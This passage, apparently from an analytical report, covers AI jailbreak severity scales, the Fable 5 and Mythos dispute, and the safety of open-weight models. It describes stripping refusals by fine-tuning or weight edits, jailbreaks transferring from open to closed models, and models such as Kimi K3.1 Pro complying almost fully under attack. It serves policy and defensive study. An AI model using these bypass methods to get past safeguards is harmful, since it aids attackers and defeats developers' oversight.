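Anthropic blocked the technique with the new classifier, but it admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It didn't say how many more. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this is the harm predicted in the earlier post, and that attackers can use other models.

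Anthropic has the better case about what Amazon's researchers got from Fable. It's much less clear what else the technique could have done. The researchers used known or planted flaws, so the success of weaker models shows that these tasks were easy, but not that the technique worked only on easy tasks. To find out, testers would have to try it on something that Mythos can do and weaker models can't, such as finding a subtle flaw that nobody knows about. Neither Anthropic's public account nor Sacks's describes such a test. The administration's worry was therefore reasonable on 12 June, but nobody has publicly shown that the technique gave access to any ability unique to Mythos.

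### A draft scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. It gets the top score if the model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse could have severe consequences.
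- Breadth is the number of different targets and kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted tester is keeping confidential, can score zero.

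The sum of the scores gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while getting a model to reproduce a simple database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

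If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because the scale is meant to measure what attackers gain. Without this rule, a well-known technique that worked on the first try on dozens of tasks could score high on the other three axes even if it produced only textbook material.

The total also sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, because the developer can't fix the weakness soon, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. A company therefore can't argue down a high score once it has calculated it, though it can still score the individual axes too low.

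### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in logging software that an enormous number of programs used.

Suppose first that this happens in December 2021, when no other tool can find the flaw. The capability gain is very high, because the attacker has a secret way into systems around the world. If the technique finds only this one flaw, its breadth is zero. A difficult technique known only to one trusted tester would also score low on the last two axes, so the total could look modest. The rule about raising the level exists for cases like this, and the draft gives a hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as an example.

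Suppose someone uses the same technique today and the model gives the same answer. Only the tools available to everyone else have changed. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The other axes no longer matter, even if the technique is now public and easy to use.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0, because weaker models could produce everything in the demonstration. Sacks was instead judging what Mythos could do if its guardrails failed. The scale can't resolve that disagreement, since the two sides would give different scores on the first axis, but it does make clear what evidence would settle it.

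### Who sets the baseline?

Capability gain depends on what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic's list includes scanners, public collections of exploits and other publicly deployed resources, and its June post also counted weaker AI models. Counting weaker models makes sense when they will do the work for anyone who asks, as Anthropic says they did with the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

It's harder to say whether a model counts as an existing tool if it does the work only when jailbroken. FAR.AI estimated in July that finding a universal jailbreak that gets Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks cost $24. Counting jailbroken models as existing tools lets the company with the weakest safeguards set the baseline for everyone, but if they're excluded, the scale may exaggerate what a patient attacker gains.

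A company can also raise the baseline through its own releases. Five of the eight models in Anthropic's comparison were earlier or smaller versions of Claude. Including them is reasonable, because the harm to a victim is the same whichever company's model helped the attacker. But each strong model a company releases can then make jailbreaks of its next one look less serious.

Scoring stops at CJS-0 if a jailbreak provides no gain, but even a slight gain makes the other three scores count. A broad, easy and public technique could then be rated well above CJS-0. A company with a launch to protect therefore benefits most from a lenient judgement about whether there is any gain.

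### Who does the grading?

The draft scale doesn't require an outside assessor. Anthropic says it will use the scale to guide its own response to new findings. For the most severe, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It has also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks. Its partners in drafting the scale are more independent than its own staff, but several build competing models, and Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic.

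CNAS proposes giving the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would take in each report, reproduce the attack and variations on it, and try it on models from across the industry before deciding how serious it is. Trying variations would address the main gap in the evidence about Fable. CNAS also suggests different axes:

| CNAS axis | What it asks | Closest axis in Anthropic's draft |
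|---|---|---|
| Universality | How many requests and subjects does it work for? | Breadth |
| Depth | Does it last through a long conversation or an agent's work? | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous is the material, and is it available elsewhere? | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can get or reproduce it? | Discoverability |

Depth is a useful addition. The Opus 4.6 experiment suggests that some jailbreaks barely affect single answers but do much more damage to an agent's work, which a score based on short answers would not measure.

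Government assessors have conflicts of interest too. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration's motives were in doubt because of its hostility to Anthropic. He wants Congress to set clear rules for testing and approving models. The legal basis for the June order is also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the powers behind it were never designed for AI systems that people use over the internet. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

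Having CAISI make the technical assessment and someone else decide how to respond would be better than what happened in June. CAISI already has experience attacking these systems, and it could publish the reasons for its assessment. It would still need enough independence to tell its own department that a jailbreak was minor.

Other scoring systems define seriousness differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, gives a score out of ten. A quarter of the score is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique breaks, and another 15% is the share of individual models. The rest depends on how flexible the technique is and how dangerous its results are. A technique found to break models from all five tested vendors, rather than just one, gains two points from the vendor share alone. This is useful for a defender who wants to know how many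 products need fixing. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak is less serious when other available models can already do the same thing. A technique that breaks every company's model could therefore score high on 0DIN's scale but zero on Anthropic's if the answers are easy to get elsewhere.

### Does a weaker model excuse every later bypass?

Comparing a jailbreak with available tools is reasonable. If an attacker can get the same help from a model that anyone can download, shutting down Fable 5 protects almost nobody and takes a good tool from people who use it to repair software. But the comparison has to cover what the technique can do in general. Kimi K2.7's ability to match the outputs in one report is good evidence about those outputs, but much weaker evidence about the next report, which might use the same weakness on a harder problem.

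The baseline also keeps rising. Moussouris predicted in June that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. If one did, even a universal jailbreak that released all of Fable 5's hacking ability could have a capability gain of zero and be rated CJS-0. That rating might be right for deciding whether to withdraw Fable, since attackers would no longer need it. But it would be a badly misleading measure of danger, because it would fall to zero just when the most people could carry out the attack.

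## What changes when the weights are public?

Suppose the person who asked a company's chatbot for ransomware gives up and downloads an open-weight model instead. This model may contain just as much information about encryption and software flaws. But its developer isn't running it, so they can't block the request or find out that someone made it.

### What becomes of each layer

Someone who downloads a model can run it without the classifiers that a company applies to every request on its hosted service. Some developers publish a classifier for use with their models, as Meta does with Llama Guard, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. A probe that reads the model's activations is no harder to avoid, because the user also controls the software that would run the probe.

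Account controls don't survive either. A developer that publishes weights gives the same model to everyone, including people it would have banned.

Developers can't monitor requests and answers that stay on the user's own machine, which makes repeated attempts much easier. Someone who needs 1,000 tries to get one harmful answer from a hosted model may lose their account long before then, but with a model running at home they can leave a program trying all night. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that monitoring, classifiers and limits on users can't reliably carry over to open-weight models because they depend on controlling access.

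That leaves refusal training, which is part of the weights. Developers put very different amounts of effort into it. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study of attacks on open-weight models, quotes Meta as saying it puts developers who use Llama "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Llama also had the study's largest gap between resistance to single prompts and resistance to longer conversations. The study suggests that this gap is connected to Meta's approach, though its evidence for each company's priorities comes partly from the company's own reports.

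Some recent open-weight models refuse few cybersecurity requests to begin with. According to the US standards agency NIST, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused the UK institute's reverse-engineering tasks, but it stopped refusing when the testers tried again.

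Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and said it would publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests for FAR.AI in which the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under attack.

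### Why refusals are cheap to remove

Fine-tuning can remove the refusals themselves. This takes far less compute than building a model, because pretraining, which uses most of the compute, is already done and refusal training left the knowledge in place. Fine-tuning changes a model most where its predictions differ most from the new examples, so a model that can already write an answer but is unlikely to start it needs little change. Teaching a model a subject it never learned takes much more training, which is why some developers try to keep dangerous material out of pretraining.

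Research on which parts of the weights produce refusals supports this explanation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) traced refusal in two models to changes in 1% to 2% of their parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Removing those changes ended the refusals and preserved the models' general abilities. The paper also warns about publishing a model's base version alongside the finished one. Base models follow instructions poorly but have no refusals to remove.

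If refusal training only hides abilities, removing the refusals should make a model more willing without making it much more skilled. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a study in which removing refusals raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed how easily fine-tuning could subvert safety training, and Qi and colleagues showed that users could weaken it without meaning to. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, summarise this work as showing that a few harmful examples can be enough to subvert safety training.

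*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) found that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without any harmful examples. This also matters for closed models that customers can fine-tune, because a company that screens the training data for harmful text would find none. Other techniques edit the weights without fine-tuning. According to Young, they need only a few hundred prompts and a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that this kind of edit preserved the quality of answers to harmless questions better than fine-tuning did.

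The same weakness can cause accidents. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own paperwork and end up with one that refuses less often. It may not notice unless it repeats the safety tests afterwards.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much ability a model loses when its refusals are removed. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences against tampering. They tried nine kinds of change on each model, with 40 configurations of each. For each model and kind of change, they kept the version that gave the most harmful help while losing no more than a tenth of its original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. An automated grader then scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they were compliant, specific and convincing.

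All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective change. The limit on lost ability makes this result much more meaningful. Without it, some altered models gave answers that looked harmful but had lost so much ability that the answers might have been useless. The limit is only approximate, because the ability test used 560 questions, which gives a score of 60% a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The grader also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

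Even so, the worst prompt-based jailbreaks that Nikolić and colleagues tested reduced accuracy far more. Once the refusals are gone, a user can ask plainly, so the model doesn't have to decode a disguised request or maintain the disguise through a long task.

Newer models aren't reliably harder to change. Young compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that, depending on the pair and the technique, the newer model kept from 26 percentage points less refusal than the older one to 37 points more.

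### Fixes that reach only the willing

When someone reports a jailbreak of a hosted model, the developer can retrain a classifier and protect every customer's conversations at once. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and ask people to switch.

Ordinary software has the same problem, but security updates still do a lot of good because people install them to protect themselves. A jailbreak fix protects other people from the user, so the users it is meant to stop have the best reason to keep the old version. A bank that runs the model for customer service will probably upgrade, but an attacker can keep using any old copy.

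The UK AI Security Institute said in July 2026 that a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access or withdraw the model. It says these options are "lost permanently". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that people can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model, which could make a release catastrophically irreversible. An order like the one in June could stop companies from distributing or hosting a model, but it couldn't delete the copies people already had.

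A jailbreak discovered next year may work for a few days on a hosted service before the company blocks it, but it will keep working on copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A developer therefore has to judge an open-weight release partly by attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

### Fifteen times easier than what?

According to the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 trends report, its experts took about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for open-weight models and about five hours for well-defended closed ones. That is a 15-fold difference, the figure given in the published summary of Davies's talk. The institute's own chart labels the difference only as more than tenfold.

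The ratio depends heavily on which closed model is used. The open-weight models were only about 1.5 times easier to break than the leading closed model, which the same team broke in about 30 minutes. The institute acknowledges that breaking open-weight models took a similar amount of time to breaking models from companies with weaker defenses.

The fifteenfold figure is therefore better evidence of how much good hosted safeguards help than of a fixed difference between open and closed models. A company that keeps its weights secret but invests little in classifiers gets only a small part of the benefit.

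In another respect, the figure understates the difference, because it counts only the time needed to find a jailbreak. A jailbreak that took five hours to find on a hosted model may stop working the following week, and the company may ban the attacker's account, whereas one found in 20 minutes on a downloaded model will work on that copy indefinitely. The measurements are also from 2025, and Davies said at the time that there had been "much, much less progress" where attackers could change the weights. If the best hosted safeguards have improved faster since then, the ratio for the best-protected models is now higher.

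### When a jailbreak carries over to a closed model

Publishing one company's weights can also make another company's closed model easier to attack. CNAS (2026) notes that closed models had been hard to jailbreak because attackers couldn't see their internal parameters. In what researchers call transfer, an attacker develops a prompt on an open-weight model, where they can watch what happens inside and practise as often as necessary, and then tries it on a closed model. The closed model's developer sees none of the practice.

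Jailbreaks may transfer between models because they exploit something the models have in common. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may represent it in similar ways, and a prompt that gets past one model's refusals may then affect another's. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open-weight models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts.

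To measure how alike two models were, they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, which they called its neighbours. They then calculated

similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) ÷ (neighbour pairs found in at least one).

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity is 50 ÷ 150, or about 0.33. Few pairs of models scored above 0.5.

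The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between very similar models, although they sometimes transferred well between dissimilar ones. This measures how well researchers can predict which jailbreaks will transfer, not how many do, since two models can be vulnerable to the same few prompts and resist all the others.

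This correlation could have another cause, such as two developers using the same safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore took three pairs of models from different families and made the first model in each pair more similar to the second. In one pair, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, strong jailbreaks of the first model then succeeded more often on the second. This is good evidence that similarity itself helps jailbreaks transfer, but all the targets were open-weight models without a company's classifiers to protect them.

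In tests, some jailbreaks transfer from open-weight to closed models far more often than others. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) developed prompts on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, then tried them on OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weakest of seven attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time on o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the strongest succeeded 64.0% and 71.3% of the time. Both closed models date from 2025 and are much weaker than today's leading models.

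A high rate also doesn't show that the attacker needed an open-weight model. Some prompts work on many models because they exploit a common weakness, and a patient attacker could have found them by working directly on the closed model. To measure how much public weights help, researchers would have to compare two equally skilled teams given the same amount of time, only one of which has an open-weight model to practise on.

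Professional attackers of these systems give different accounts of how jailbreaks transfer from open-weight models to frontier systems. In CyberScoop's September 2026 interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, discusses jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". Fredrikson helped write the 2023 paper that made such transfer famous, so he may be referring to older systems. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an August interview with The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says that attacks built with access to a model's internals transfer less well now that companies' private training methods have diverged. He says their modern successor is automated search directly against the closed model, as in the Boundary Point attack.

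Gleave's account fits the findings of Angell and colleagues, since models should become less alike as their training diverges. It also fits FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol using mostly public techniques. Jailbreaks still transfer between models, and a partly successful prompt gives an attacker a useful start. But little public evidence shows that a jailbreak developed entirely on an open-weight model can now get past the best hosted safeguards without further work.

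### What outsiders can do with the weights

Defenders can use open-weight models too. Arditi et al. and Deng et al. studied how refusal works, and Han et al. trained and tested a defence. All three groups needed access to the weights, which a chatbot's website doesn't provide.

Public weights also let other people check the results. An open-weight model stays the same for as long as someone keeps a copy, whereas nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model once the company has changed or retired it. Hossain and colleagues published their testing software so that others could run the same attacks on new models. Sirisha Rambhatla, a member of the team, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that open-weight models "remain essential to AI research and accountability". The UK AI Security Institute credits open weights with allowing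 widespread red-teaming and reducing market concentration.

Transfer may also have a defensive use. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether jailbreaks aimed at large models also work on small ones. If they usually do, a company could run each request through a small model first and check whether its answer is harmful before the large model responds.

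People who use an open-weight model may still be subject to a company's safeguards, because the largest models are hard to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the three-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, which requires heavy compression, a model that size takes up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many people will therefore use it through a hosting company, which can add classifiers, ban accounts and monitor traffic much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Angell and colleagues recommend classifiers outside the model because a company can test and upgrade them without retraining the model.

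Hosting companies decide for themselves whether to do this. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that lower costs, privacy and greater control are driving adoption of open-weight models, but that many organisations aren't addressing the risks. A customer blocked by one host can also look for a less careful one, or rent hardware and run the model without safeguards.

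## Can an open-weight model be made safe before release?

A developer can't recall published weights or control how people run them, so it has to do most of its safety work before release. It can test how dangerous an attacker could make the model, and keep the weights private if the risk is too high. It can also try to build a model that never learned the dangerous material, or one that is hard to retrain.

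### Attacking the model first

Developers used to test open-weight models mainly by checking how often the models refused harmful requests. This measures a model as released, but an attacker can change the model afterwards. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

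"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker who knows how to train models and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, with the methods it uses for its own reasoning models. Some extra training brought refusals close to 0% while the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one copy on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

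On one set of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%, so a test of refusals alone would not have revealed this ability.

To judge how dangerous the altered gpt-oss was, the researchers compared it with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", its rating for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

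Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but it clearly led on only one of the four in-house tests. The other models hadn't been given the same hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what open-weight models could already do. When the researchers compared the unaltered models, on most tests at least one of the others scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

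Hostile training improved the model's hacking ability much less. It used 264 practice challenges that required the model to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. The model's score on separate professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints. The altered model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches.

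OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two findings in support of release. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model hadn't reached High in either area, and the biology tests suggested that the release wouldn't greatly advance what open models could do. The second finding is a weak basis for release by itself. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level.

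### Attackers who come later

OpenAI's result describes what a strong team could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. The team admitted that it might not have reached the model's full potential. Its hacking challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The team also gave the model fairly simple tools and didn't try to restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

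It did consider attackers who keep trying, and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Defenders might notice that many attempts on a live network, but a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws could afford them.

AI companies were working hard to fix the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, at the end of 2025. By the following summer, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from failed approaches more consistently than earlier open models. It completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*, though it didn't achieve full code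 execution on any of 41 tasks involving Google Chrome's JavaScript engine.

K3 is a different and much larger model, so its progress doesn't show that anyone could bring gpt-oss to the same level. But K3's later development illustrates how quickly a worst-case estimate can go out of date. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Three months after K3's release, its successor solved 81.0%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the successor as the same model with much more post-training.

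Few attackers could afford that much training, but a rival company or a government might. A worst-case test of K3 in July would have had to account for that possibility. Such tests are far more informative than counting refusals, but because the weights stay public, their estimates become less reliable as attack methods improve.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains little. OpenAI tried a limited version of this with gpt-oss by filtering out some hazardous biology and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. The halving made little difference. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been reduced in this way.

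In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training text much more aggressively. The team, mostly from the research nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, including one on unfiltered text for comparison.

The filter has two stages. Software first checks each document against a list of keywords related to biological threats. About 92% of documents pass and go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 documents, can then check the rest and restore the harmless ones. Because the classifier processes so few documents, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

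For the main stage of pretraining, the researchers dropped every document the keyword check caught, which was 8.4% of the total and must have included a lot of harmless biology. They used the classifier only in a shorter final stage, and only for some models.

To see what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that cover knowledge related to biological weapons but are fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't lower their scores on subjects other than biology.

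The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 24,453 scientific documents about the missing subjects, going through them twice. This came to about 305 million tokens and 10,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models resisted the retraining through all 10,000 steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred.

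Training on unrelated, harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back either. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own paperwork is therefore unlikely to remove this safeguard by accident, though it might accidentally remove the model's refusals.

The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. Even at $10 an hour for each GPU, that would cost $340, compared with the millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They think good training data is the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. That seems plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because the researchers already had suitable documents.

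It's also uncertain how well the result applies to leading models. The researchers stopped scaling up the unfiltered model's training once it passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, which is hardly better than the score from always choosing the longest answer. Tests on a model this weak in the subject can't show whether a much stronger one could infer the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

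Training the models on false information didn't help. The researchers had Claude rewrite the biology documents with errors in them and mixed the results into the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even inaccurate text about biology made them better at guessing.

### When the user supplies the facts

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. An AI agent that can search the web could find such passages by itself.

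The researchers point out that the model may add little if a person could find the same information with a search tool. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a project that has to combine hundreds of papers, where a capable model could save an attacker a lot of reading and thought.

The same weakness is useful to legitimate users. A vaccine laboratory could supply its own papers to a filtered model and recover some of the knowledge that filtering removed. On a hosted service, a company could limit access to a library of sensitive biology to approved researchers, but nobody can enforce that limit on a downloaded model.

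### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot instead tried to avoid teaching its model hacking skills. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company traced this to security material in the text used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For the open-weight release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

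Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model supplied. The table combines figures from AsiaOne and Constantin.

| Model | Tasks solved |
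|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The uncut version improved on K3 by about 57 percentage points and the released version by about 48, so roughly five-sixths of the improvement didn't depend on the material Moonshot removed.

Even the 9.5-point reduction is uncertain. All four scores match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. A larger test could give the same percentages, but if there were only 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer tasks after the cuts, and chance could easily explain a difference that small.

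An attacker might also make up the difference with a few more attempts. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, a model that solved 81.0% of tasks within three attempts would have a 42.5% chance of success on each attempt, and would solve about 94% within five. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so reaching 94% would probably take more than five attempts, but extra attempts on a downloaded model require only computing time.

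Outside tests confirm that the released model, K3.1 Pro, is still good at hacking. It scored 64% on a set of cybersecurity tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 41% for K3 and 57% for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). DeepSeek's model had done better on Moonshot's own test. These results can't show what the cuts achieved, because they don't include the model without them.

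Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would advance the overall frontier of hacking ability, which is a more modest goal than making the model harmless. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, including organisations with old software that nobody has checked for flaws. But the comparison with closed models covers only ability. Someone who uses a closed model for an attack also has to get past its classifiers and avoid losing the account, whereas FAR.AI's attacks overcame K3.1 Pro's own refusals almost completely.

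The most useful missing experiment would be to fine-tune the released model on security material and measure how quickly the removed skill returns. Outsiders with enough hardware could try this, since Moonshot AI offers the weights for download on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* Hugging Face page, but no such result appears to be public. Two facts suggest that the skill would return more easily than the biology did in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot started from K3, which was already pretrained, so the cuts couldn't remove anything K3 had learned in pretraining. The released model also solves most of the tasks already, so an attacker would be improving a skill rather than teaching it from nothing.

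### Training a model to resist training

A developer can instead leave the knowledge in and try to make the safeguard survive further training. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed an influential method in 2024. During safety training, software repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attack would work less well. In outline, it looks for weights W that minimise

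average harm(A(W)) + λ × loss of ability(W).

Here A(W) is the model after a simulated attack A, the average is over all simulated attacks, and λ sets how much the developer prioritizes keeping the model useful. Ordinary refusal training reduces only the harm done by W itself, so it gives no protection once someone trains the model for a few more steps.

The method's main weakness is its reliance on simulated attacks. A real attacker can choose different data, train for longer or change the weights in another way, and the formula doesn't guarantee protection against that. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because simulating attacks takes a lot of computation and the method is delicate. They report that two later evaluations, by Che and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. The treated models also wrote less fluently and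 got worse at unrelated tasks.

Claims of tamper resistance are only as reliable as the attacks used to test them. All five specially defended models that Hossain and colleagues tested failed under the most effective attack, but a developer who had tried only one or two attacks might have honestly reported that a defence worked.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier research had found to be the most tamper-resistant of the methods applied after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains the model to produce scrambled activations on dangerous subjects and its usual activations on harmless ones. They also tried a version of circuit breaking that trains against simulated interference with the activations, which is closely related to the method of Tamirisa and colleagues. The table summarises the results for filtering and circuit breaking.

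| What the attacker does | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks biology questions plainly | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |
| Fine-tunes on harmless text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Fine-tunes on biology documents | Holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Puts the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tunes and puts the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

The two methods have nearly opposite weaknesses, and combining them worked better than using either alone. But an attacker who can fine-tune the model can also put text in its prompt, so the last row matters most for open weights. The combination could still be valuable for casual users who download a model and never change it.

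Fine-tuning is easier to defend against when the developer runs it. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's servers. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for this situation that temporarily attaches a small add-on to make the model comply with harmful requests. The model then learns little from harmful examples in the customer's data. When training ends, the company removes the add-on, which restores the original refusals, and a second add-on strengthens them. The defence depends on the company controlling the process, so someone with downloaded weights can fine-tune without it.

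### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Filtering worked much better on biology in *Deep Ignorance* than on hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. *Deep Ignorance* filtered a small model's data from the start and measured what the model knew, while the Kimi experiment changed the later training of a very large model and measured what it could do. But there are also good reasons to expect filtering to work differently on the two subjects.

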